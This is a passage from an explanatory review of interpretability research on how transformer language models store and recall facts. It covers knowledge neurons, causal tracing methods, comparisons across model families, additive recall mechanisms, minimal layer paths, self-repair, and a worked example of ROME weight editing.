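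In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar instead of facts. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences in which the determiner agrees with its noun in one sentence ("Carl cures those horses") but not the other ("Carl cures that horses"). In BERT, they found one neuron in layer 9 for "these" and "those" and another in layer 10 for "this" and "that". The method identified the plural neuron for every noun they tested with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of the nouns with "this" and 75% of the nouns with "that".

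By the usual measures, grammatical number was about as localised as facts. With the thresholds at their starting values, the search returned an average of 1.9 to 8.9 neurons on six tests of grammar and 0.2 to 10.5 on six factual relations, and both kinds of neuron lay mostly in the top layers. The familiar figure of two to five neurons partly results from tuning, because in the procedure that Niu and colleagues followed, the researcher adjusts one threshold until the number of neurons falls in that range.

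Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search for that neuron had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together. They call these regularities "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

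Intervening on the neurons also rarely changed which determiner BERT preferred. On one test, BERT preferred the grammatical determiner in 100% of the sentences before the intervention and 94.8% afterwards. On three similar tests, the share fell by between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. Results for facts varied more. In an evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, edits to knowledge neurons changed the answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

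Whether these neurons "carry" an answer therefore depends on how their effect is measured and what threshold is used. They have a clear effect on the probabilities of words but almost none on which word the model prefers. The grammar result shows that a search can return a few neurons for something nobody would call a stored fact. The neurons may still be involved in facts, because Niu and colleagues think the network probably handles facts and grammar by the same means.

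Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on sentences that test grammar, and the early and late sites were no longer distinct. The sites were also not distinct in many of the factual maps the team examined.

### How the map changes with the method

A researcher running a causal trace must choose how to corrupt the subject, how to score the recovery and how many layers to restore together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much these choices matter, mostly on the models and tasks of the original studies.

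Instead of adding noise, they first corrupted the prompt by replacing its subject with a similar one that had the same number of tokens, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, GPT-2 XL's clear MLP peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared. With noise, the peak was two to five times as high at every window size they tried.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so that later parts malfunction regardless of the information they receive. Their evidence comes from a simpler task, in which GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Some attention heads (separate units within an attention block) help by copying the name. On clean prompts, these heads directed 58% of their attention to "Mary". They were just as selective after the names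 were swapped, with the roles of the two names reversed, but after noise they split their attention almost evenly, 26% to 21%. Restoring the heads that steer these copying heads fully recovered the answer after a swap, but only about half recovered it after noise.

A swap also removes less information than noise does. The Colosseum is another famous monument in a European capital, so only the states that distinguish Paris from Rome matter in this experiment. Noise can also destroy the information that the subject is a monument. The two experiments may disagree partly because they measure different things, and Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the noise results as illusory. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did.

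The score matters as well. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. The main alternative is the logit difference, which subtracts the model's raw score for a wrong answer from its raw score for the right one, before the softmax turns scores into probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$$

The two measures can rank the same states differently because the softmax isn't linear. If the other scores stay the same, raising the score for "Paris" by 2 lifts a probability of 1% to about 7%, but a probability of 30% to about 76%. Ranking by probability therefore favours states that largely restore the answer by themselves.

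Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of the MLPs over all layers and compared the total at the last subject token with the total at the middle subject tokens. When they corrupted the subject with noise and measured the effects by probability, as in the original study, the total at the last token was 1.74 times as large. When they used the logit difference instead, it was only 0.77 times as large, so the middle tokens mattered more. When they swapped in another subject instead of adding noise, the last token had the larger effect on both measures, but the ratio fell from 4.33 with probability to 1.22 with the logit difference. The special role of the last subject token, one of the three parts of the storage hypothesis, is therefore much less certain in GPT-2 XL than the original maps suggest.

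Another weakness of probability is that it can't fall below zero. In the task with John and Mary, the right name had only a 3% probability after the swap, so a head that suppresses that name could lower its probability by at most three percentage points. Zhang and Nanda missed one such head when they used probability but found it when they used the logit difference.

The last choice is how many layers to restore at once. Meng and colleagues restored ten MLPs together because restoring a single one had almost no effect. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten layers together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as restoring the same layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Neighbouring layers may work together, or a block of restored layers may keep corrupted information from getting through. Either way, with a ten-layer window, a peak "at layer 17" is the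 joint effect of restoring layers 13 to 22.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped subjects and the logit difference. But a swap needs a suitable partner with the same number of tokens, which not every subject has. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed a corruption that works without one. They distinguish two kinds of damage. Replacing an activation deletes the information it carried, which is the intended effect, but the replacement may also mislead the model, for example by resembling some other subject. To keep the second kind small, they replace the subject's token vectors with a constant *a*, the same for every prompt, and train it to leave as little of the probability missing as possible after the restoration:

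$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(0,\; P(o) - P_{a,\,\mathrm{restored}}(o)\big)\big]$$

A constant can't contain information about the particular subject. On facts not used in the training, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer a probability of 30.6% in clean runs, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise apparently leaves some information about the subject.

Li and Janson found that the late site became much sharper. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the end of the prompt repaired 42.6% of the damage, while with noise, restoring any five-layer window repaired at most 20.2%. In windows around layers 15 to 23, where little seems to happen, the average effect fell from 7.0% to 1.7%. Layers 30, 32 and 34 each had an effect of more than 8% alone. But the constant used for the corruption is different for each component, so each is tested under the corruption that suits it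 best. The figures are therefore closer to the most a component can contribute than to what it contributes under one fixed kind of damage.

### Different wordings of one fact

If a fact had a fixed place in the network, different wordings of it should lead to the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization*, using a standard collection of facts with several wordings each. For every fact, they found the knowledge neurons for each wording, then divided the number of neurons that appeared for more than one wording by the total number of distinct neurons. If three wordings had four neurons each, with two neurons appearing twice and eight appearing once, the fact would score 2/10, or 0.2.

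They set a threshold on this score and called the facts below it inconsistent. According to three different methods of finding the neurons, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in Llama 3 8B. Even the consistent facts had average scores between 0.16 and 0.25, so most of their neurons were found for only one wording. The inconsistent facts averaged 0.03 or 0.04.

Chen and colleagues then erased neurons by setting the corresponding weights to zero. In Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact had a success score of 0.34 out of 1 on that wording, but only 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all the wordings of an inconsistent fact raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but it also lowered the score for leaving unrelated facts intact from 0.90 to 0.50 and roughly doubled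 the model's perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text.

They concluded that knowledge neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects the neurons that suit the query. The same results could also arise if a fact involved many neurons, each with a small part, and the search picked out a different handful of the strongest ones for each wording. On either interpretation, most facts in the newer Llama model have no small, fixed set of neurons that carries the answer under every wording.

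Causal tracing is sensitive to wording too. Besides the three Eiffel Tower prompts that peaked at different layers, Benz and colleagues tried several prompts about the Space Needle in GPT-2 XL. The trace for its location peaked at layer 18 with "The Space Needle is located in downtown" and at layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". When they applied the unembedding to lower layers, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring words at layers 3 and 2. They suspected that the model was matching "Seattle" to "downtown". When they moved "downtown" much earlier, in "In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of", this early sign of "Seattle" disappeared, and the trace again peaked at layer 14. The wording of a prompt can therefore supply part of the answer, and a trace of that prompt will mix this contribution with what the model has stored about the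 subject.

### Newer model families

Findings about GPT-2 XL matter today mainly if they carry over to later designs. Meng and colleagues also traced two larger models, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Both had the early and late sites, but attention in the first few layers at the last subject token had more effect than in GPT-2 XL.

The role of early attention came into dispute when *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models, including GPT and Llama models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on the larger model's output. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the strongest effect. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and the DeepSeek model based on it, restoring early attention outputs had a notably strong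 effect.

Choe and colleagues got a different result from a severing test. They restored a hidden state and then held either the attention or the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, as in the experiment on GPT-2 XL. They did this in the layers where the effects were most concentrated and measured how much of the indirect effect disappeared.

| Model | Indirect effect lost without attention | Indirect effect lost without MLPs |
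|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | -0.1% | 83.6% |

By this measure, the Qwen model depends on its MLPs about as heavily as the Llama model does. Choe and colleagues argue that severing underestimates the role of attention, since information can reach the same position by other routes. They therefore used a cruder intervention, setting all attention or all MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in five consecutive layers. They then counted how many of the model's fifty highest-scoring words resembled words that Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Blocking early attention substantially reduced this count in the Qwen-based models, and Choe and colleagues concluded that these models store many of their facts in early attention.

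That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The count of related words shows whether the model can gather information about the Space Needle in general, not whether it can retrieve Seattle. Attention at that position also does other things, such as combining the tokens of a name, and a model that can't combine them will fail even if its facts are stored elsewhere. Choe and colleagues addressed part of this objection by repeating the restoration experiment on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Early attention remained stronger in the Qwen-based models than in the GPT family.

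The division between families also has exceptions. Early attention contributed heavily in GPT-2 Large too, and blocking it clearly harmed Llama 3.2 3B. The DeepSeek models generally resembled the models they came from, although one gave inconsistent results. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these explained the pattern.

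*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) included a larger Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters. In that model, the MLPs at the last subject token had the strongest early effect, followed by early attention. Choe and colleagues had likewise described the Qwen family as using both. Early attention does seem to matter more in Qwen models than in most Llama models, but it outweighs the MLPs only in some models and tests.

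The 2026 paper is mainly about masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, beginning with the tokens they predict most confidently. Each token can use information from the whole text, including the words after it. In an ordinary language model, the last token of a name has an obvious role because it is the first with access to the whole name. Any token of the name could fill that role in a masked diffusion model.

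To trace such a model, the researchers put eight blanks after the prompt, added noise to the subject as usual and measured the probability of the answer at the first blank. They compared LLaDA with a Llama model of the same size, and Dream with the Qwen model whose weights its developers had started from. All four had the same two sites. MLPs dominated in the early to middle layers at the last subject token, and attention dominated in the upper layers where the answer appears. Dream may have inherited this arrangement from Qwen. LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch, so it is stronger evidence that the arrangement doesn't depend on processing text from left to right.

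The early site was weaker in the diffusion models. Among the third of facts on which each model was most confident, restoring the best state repaired 85.9% of the damage in Llama compared with 31.0% in LLaDA, and 77.0% in Qwen compared with 52.6% in Dream. The gap remained when the researchers compared facts on which the paired models were equally confident. They inferred that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. Corruption might also return more easily in these models, because a restored state keeps receiving information from later words that are already corrupted.

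Two other methods supported the location of the early site. One scored MLP outputs by their gradients, similar to the method for finding knowledge neurons, and the other set MLP outputs to zero. Their rankings of the layers had correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with the ranking from causal tracing. Gradients worked less well for Meng and colleagues in GPT-2 XL, where the maps were too scattered to show the early site. The agreement in the diffusion models is for windows of ten layers, so it supports a broad region but provides little evidence about single layers or neurons.

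### Planting information in known weights

When two methods disagree about where a model stores a fact it learned in ordinary training, there is no known answer to check them against. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024), Ting-Yun Chang, Jesse Thomason and Robin Jia therefore planted new information in a small set of weights they had chosen, then checked whether localisation methods could find it. In a second test, they removed the neurons that each method picked out and measured whether the model lost text it had memorised during its original training.

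*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes the results of the two tests as mixed. The methods, some adapted from network pruning, can find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but removing those neurons often damages the model's memory of other texts too.

The planted information is the fairest test of localisation methods because it certainly has a compact location. If a method fails to find it, there is little reason to trust that method elsewhere. A method that succeeds may still fail on ordinary facts, since normal training adjusts all the weights together and nothing forces it to put a fact in one small place. A method that ranks neurons will return a list of the top ones however widely the model has spread the fact. The damage to other texts in the deletion test suggests that, even where the listed neurons do matter, many of them are involved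 in several memories.

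## How a fact is assembled during recall

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine information from the company's name with information from the words after it, which determine which fact to recall. Both kinds of information have to reach the last token, "by", and only attention can move them there. Causal tracing finds states that can restore the answer, but it doesn't show what the model does between them.

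In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied the intermediate steps of recall in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completes correctly. In their account, MLPs in the lower layers add many facts about the subject to the hidden state at its last token. Information about the relation then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the right object from the subject's hidden state.

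### The experiments behind the three steps

To find when information reaches the last token, Geva and colleagues blocked its attention to the subject's tokens by setting the attention weights to zero, so that those tokens contributed nothing to it directly. They did this in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, and five in GPT-J, and repeated it throughout the model. In the middle to upper layers, the block lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The relation therefore seems to reach the last token before the critical information about the subject does, and the order was similar whether the prompt mentioned the subject or the relation first. The method can miss some transfers, because information may already have moved to another position below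 the blocked layers.

Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's state contains by the time attention reads it. They applied the unembedding to the state at the last subject token and listed the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". They then calculated the attributes rate, the share of the fifty that also appeared among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the average of the name's token vectors before any layer had processed them, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL. The rate measures relatedness rather than truth, though. The list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia".

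To find the source of these associations, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLPs at the last subject token to zero. In the early layers of GPT-2 XL, this lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while doing the same to attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This is the main evidence that MLPs enrich the subject representation, but it comes from GPT models. In a similar test, Choe and colleagues found that early attention played a larger role in Qwen-based models.

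For the last step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention block adds to the state at the end of the prompt. They counted an extraction when the unembedding ranked the model's eventual answer first in that addition. At least one attention block extracted the answer in 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLPs. When they stopped the last token from attending to the subject, the figure for attention fell to 30.2%. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state, so attention was not just copying a word that already stood out. Extraction also depended on the enrichment before it, since giving the attention blocks the subject's state from a lower layer cut the extraction rate by up to half.

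The experiments also suggest that attention heads may store some factual associations as well as move information that the MLPs supply. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL. The analysis is approximate because it applied the heads to raw token vectors instead of the enriched states they normally receive. Still, the link between Beats Music and Apple may depend partly on the MLP weights that enrich the name and partly on the attention weights that turn the result into "Apple".

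### Relations that a linear map can decode

If the subject's state contains many facts at once, the model needs some way of getting from that state to one particular object. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple formula could stand in for everything the model does between the two:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta\,W_r\,s + b_r$$

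Here *s* is the subject's state at a lower or middle layer, and the output approximates the final state from which the model predicts the object. The matrix $W_r$ and the vector $b_r$ are specific to a relation, such as "plays the instrument". To get $W_r$, the researchers took eight examples of the relation, calculated for each how small changes to the subject's state would change the final state, and averaged the results. This average underestimates the size of the changes, and the number β corrects for that. The researchers derived the map from the model's own computation instead of training it, so it is much less able than a probe to learn the facts itself.

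"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested whether a linear map, fitted separately for each relation, could approximate how a model gets from its internal representation of a subject to the related object. The tests covered 47 relations, including grammatical ones and stereotypes as well as facts, mainly in GPT-J. For 48% of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for most new subjects. Applying such a map to the raw token vectors worked much less well, which supports the claim that earlier layers add information about the subject to its representation.

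GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. The linear methods tended to do worst on relations whose objects are names of people or companies. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for the model to encode them linearly at one layer. Two facts that look alike as triples may therefore require quite different computations.

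Running a map backwards tests whether the model uses the information that the map decodes. GPT-J associates Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. The researchers used the inverse of $W_r$ to calculate how Davis's state would have to change for the map to produce the guitar, and put the changed state into the model. Averaged over all the relations, such changes produced the intended answer 81% of the time, while the maps predicted the model's ordinary answers only 59% of the time. So an intervention can succeed even when the map behind it predicts the model's ordinary answers rather poorly.

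The maps can also reveal a fact that the model has assembled but doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. GPT-J's top prediction was the true answer in only 2% of 11,891 prompts. A map applied to the last mention of the subject ranked the true answer first in 54% of them.

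The layers where a map works also depend on the prompt. For the sport an athlete plays, the map worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When the prompt listed each athlete's name with the sport directly after it, the map kept working in the higher layers. The researchers suspect that the state at a name first describes the subject and later switches to predicting the next word. If so, a fact can disappear from the upper layers at that position because the model doesn't need it to predict the next word.

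### Several contributions to one answer

In nearly a third of Geva and colleagues' prompts, no single attention block put the correct answer first. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, suggest this is because the model adds up several weaker contributions. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, an open model, and prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Because the unembedding turns the residual stream into scores almost linearly, they could calculate how much each head directly adds to the score for "Italy", and how much of that comes from its attention to "Colosseum" or to "country".

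Some heads read almost entirely from the subject and raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy". Others read from the relation and raise the scores of countries in general, including "Spain" as well as "Italy". Several heads do both, and the MLPs at the last token also promote countries without favouring the right one. All of these contributions add to the score for "Italy", so it can end up highest even if few of the components would rank it first on their own.

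Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. One part of the model adds 1 to the score for "yes" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "no" is always 1.5. For 12, "yes" scores 2, so the model answers "yes". For 8, "yes" scores only 1, so the model answers "no". Neither part can test for divisibility by 6 on its own, and no component contains a list of the numbers that pass.

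One of the attention heads that read from the subject promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is about which country Michael Jordan is from. This differs from the account in which the last token specifies one attribute and attention retrieves only that attribute. The extra word has little effect on the answer because nothing else in the prompt supports it.

On the additive account, a component can raise the score of the right answer without storing the fact. A head that promotes countries, for example, raises the score for "Italy" without containing anything about the Colosseum. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest heads of this kind, the model's performance didn't fall on average, which suggests that the heads' output hardly depends on the subject. Counting every component that helps the right answer would therefore give too many locations for the fact. The evidence comes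 from a small, handwritten set of prompts, and the researchers accepted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten words. Their preliminary results suggest that, in larger models, the heads that read from the relation depend more on the subject.

The same account may partly explain why a model trained on "A is B" often fails to complete "B is A". Enriching A and then extracting B is a one-way process, and strengthening it doesn't help the model recall A from B. Chughtai and colleagues call their evidence for this indirect.

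Layers' contributions are added together, but a layer often partly cancels what the previous one added. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and -1 opposite). In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about -0.2. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed accordingly. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones.

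Much of the evidence for gradual enrichment comes from GPT-2, which showed no such pattern. In a Llama model, a word decoded from one layer's output with the unembedding might be a candidate that the next layer removes. Patrawala and colleagues measured these corrections on ordinary text, so it is hard to tell how much they matter for facts. In Llama 3.1 8B, they were most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation.

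### Minimal sets of layers

Removing ten layers of MLPs at a time can show that the lower layers matter, but not how many of them a particular fact needs. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for small sets of layers that are enough to produce the answer. They call a set of layers a path if the model still answers correctly when only those layers process the entity's name, and a minimal path if the model needs every layer in the set. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36, on 2,000 prompts each. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

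They began by finding the layer after which the name needs no more processing. An operation called "lock" takes the output *O* of layer ℓ at the name's tokens and copies it over the outputs of all higher layers at the same tokens:

$$\mathrm{lock}(\ell):\quad O^{(\ell+k)} \leftarrow O^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

The model processes the rest of the prompt as usual, so the last token can still attend to the name, but the name's state no longer changes. The researchers locked the state at each layer in turn, from the bottom up, until the model answered "German", which happened at layer 9 in their illustration.

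Some of the layers up to that point might still be unnecessary. To test this, the researchers used a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which has the answer "English". The two names have the same number of tokens and stand in the same place. An operation called "isolate" then lets only the chosen layers, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_n$, process Merkel's name. With *I* for a layer's input at the name's tokens and *E* for the token vectors of Merkel's name, it makes three kinds of replacement:

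$$\begin{aligned} I^{(\alpha_1)} &\leftarrow E \\ I^{(\alpha_i)} &\leftarrow O^{(\alpha_{i-1})} && \text{for } i > 1 \\ I^{(\ell)} &\leftarrow I^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{Gates}} && \text{for every other layer } \ell < \alpha_n \end{aligned}$$

Each chosen layer receives the output of the previous chosen layer, even if the two aren't adjacent. The skipped layers contain the state for Bill Gates, so a later token that attends to the name in one of those layers gets information about Gates instead of Merkel. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need Merkel's information from the skipped layers.

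The search starts from the token vectors and always takes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the Merkel example, jumping straight to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 still gives "German", so layer 4 becomes the first step. From there, the longest jump that works is to layer 8. The search continues until it reaches layer 9 or until locking the latest state produces "German".

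Hochman and colleagues looked for a second path by running the search again without requiring it to end by the layer they had found with the lock. The table gives averages for both searches. Path lengths count the token vectors as one step, and layer numbers start at 0.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Primary path: layer at which locking first works | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Primary path: length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
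| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Primary path: average skip, in layers | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Second path: layer at which it ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Second path: length | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Second path: average skip, in layers | 6.46 | 10.4 |

On average, processing the name in the lowest quarter of the network is enough for a correct answer in both models. The evidence that paths skip layers is much stronger for Qwen than for Llama, because two thirds of Llama's primary paths are unbroken runs up from the bottom layer, where the search found no layers to skip.

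Hochman and colleagues conclude that facts are spread over several layers, and reject as too simple the view that specific MLP layers store them. They think this might also explain why edits work in layers that tracing doesn't single out. But a fact can require five layers of processing without being stored in all five. As they point out, a layer on the path may only transform the name's state so that a later one can extract the fact. Combining "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person would be an example. The second paths are better evidence of distributed storage because they mostly use deeper layers, but they may share layers with the primary path, since any path that wasn't identical to it counted as different.

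The researchers also tested whether the state at the end of a path is enough by itself. They gave that state to all the higher layers and put Gates's states in all the lower ones. Llama then failed on 44.5% of its primary paths and Qwen on 56.05%. In about half of Llama's primary paths and nearly two thirds of Qwen's, at least one layer had to pass information about the name directly to later tokens before the path was complete. Enrichment and extraction therefore overlap more than a sequence of three steps suggests. About 15% of all paths needed the correct name at layer 0, which surprised the researchers because the model can hardly have retrieved the mother tongue by then. Perhaps later tokens sometimes take in the name itself and do part of the lookup at their own positions.

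The researchers also joined the beginning of each primary path to the end of the corresponding second path. At least one such hybrid worked for 35.4% of the prompts in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen. This shows that a fact can have more than two paths, and the search may have missed many. It took the longest jump each time, which excluded any path that starts with a shorter one, and the researchers tried only two upper limits for where a path could end.

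The depth of the second paths depends partly on the method. Without an upper limit, a search that prefers long jumps tends to end in deep layers. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with Merkel's most recent state on the path instead of Gates's, the second paths in Llama ended at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93. The average length of the primary paths barely changed, from 5.91 to 5.88.

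All these results come from two models of similar size and prompts that the models answer correctly with a single token. Answers of several words may behave differently, especially people's names, which were among the objects the linear maps decoded worst. A path counts as sufficient if the right word remains the most probable, even if its probability has dropped a lot.

### Backup parts and what they do to the evidence

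Other experiments have shown models compensating for damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers one at a time in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model while it was recalling facts, replacing each layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts. In one example, after they ablated the attention in layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the answer. Some MLPs in the upper layers normally lower the score of the leading word, and they lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and had seemed a likely cause of such backup behaviour.

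Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary text. They measured it as the change in the correct word's score minus the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to that score:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\mathrm{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

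If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after an ablation.

Some self-repair happens without a spare copy of the ablated component. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling alone may account for about 30% of the self-repair.

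A component may be important even if the model can do without it, because later components can compensate for its loss. Suppose an attention layer normally adds 1.0 to the score for "Apple", and later layers make up 70% of the loss when it is ablated. The score would fall by only 0.3, and with full compensation it would not fall at all. If either of two paths is enough to recall a fact, disabling them one at a time could make both seem unimportant. McGrath and colleagues therefore recommend checking how later components change after an ablation as well as measuring its overall effect.

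A path that works under intervention is not necessarily one the model normally uses. To test a path that skips many layers, Hochman and colleagues feed a deep layer a state that has bypassed all the layers in between, which never happens in an ordinary run. The deep layer may be able to find Merkel's mother tongue from that state, but normally earlier layers have already found it. The researchers say it is unclear whether models use the deeper paths in undisturbed runs or whether those paths are remnants of training. They regard the primary paths as the ones the model normally uses. These paths start from the bottom and skip few layers, so they are closer to an ordinary run, but the evidence for them also comes from replaced states.

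## What a successful weight edit shows about location

If changing one layer's weights makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it is natural to conclude that the layer stored the tower's location. Meng and colleagues used weight edits to support this kind of conclusion. They intended their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), mainly for studying how models store facts, not for updating them in practice.

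### How ROME changes a fact

ROME changes a single matrix, the $W_{proj}$ of one MLP, written *W* below. It relies on the view that the activity of all the neurons in a layer forms one key *k*, which *W* turns into a value, *Wk*. On this view, training has stored many pairs of keys and values in *W*. If the columns of a matrix *K* are the keys and the columns of *V* are the values, then *WK* is approximately *V*.

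The edit has to map a new key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$ and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat{W}K - V \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

This problem has an exact solution, so the update itself needs no further training:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}, \qquad C = KK^{\top}$$

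The added matrix has rank one, meaning that it is a column, Λ, times a row. It changes the layer's output only along Λ, by an amount that depends on how well the incoming key matches $C^{-1}k_*$. The matrix *C*, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia, describes which patterns of neuron activity are common in ordinary text. Multiplying by its inverse gives common patterns less weight, so the edit responds mainly to what is unusual about the subject.

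To get the key for the Eiffel Tower, they had the model generate 50 short random texts, added the name to the end of each, and averaged the neurons' activity at the name's last token. To get the value, they searched for a vector that makes the model complete the prompt with "Rome" when the vector replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search also penalised changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model would still describe it as a tower. After finding the key and value, they used the formula to change the weights.

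A layer with two neurons and two output numbers is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the first output favours Paris, the second favours Rome, and *W* leaves the key unchanged. The layer already has keys for the Louvre, (3, 0), and the Trevi Fountain, (0, 1). The Eiffel Tower's key is (3, 1), so its output is also (3, 1), which favours Paris. The edit should change that output to (1, 3), which favours Rome.

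$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 & -1 \\ 1/3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

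The edit has changed the Eiffel Tower's output to (1, 3), which favours Rome instead of Paris. The Louvre's output is (2, 1), which still favours Paris, and the Trevi Fountain's is (-1, 2), which still favours Rome. If the edit had used $k_*$ itself as the row, without *C*, the Louvre's output would have changed to (1.2, 1.8), which also favours Rome.

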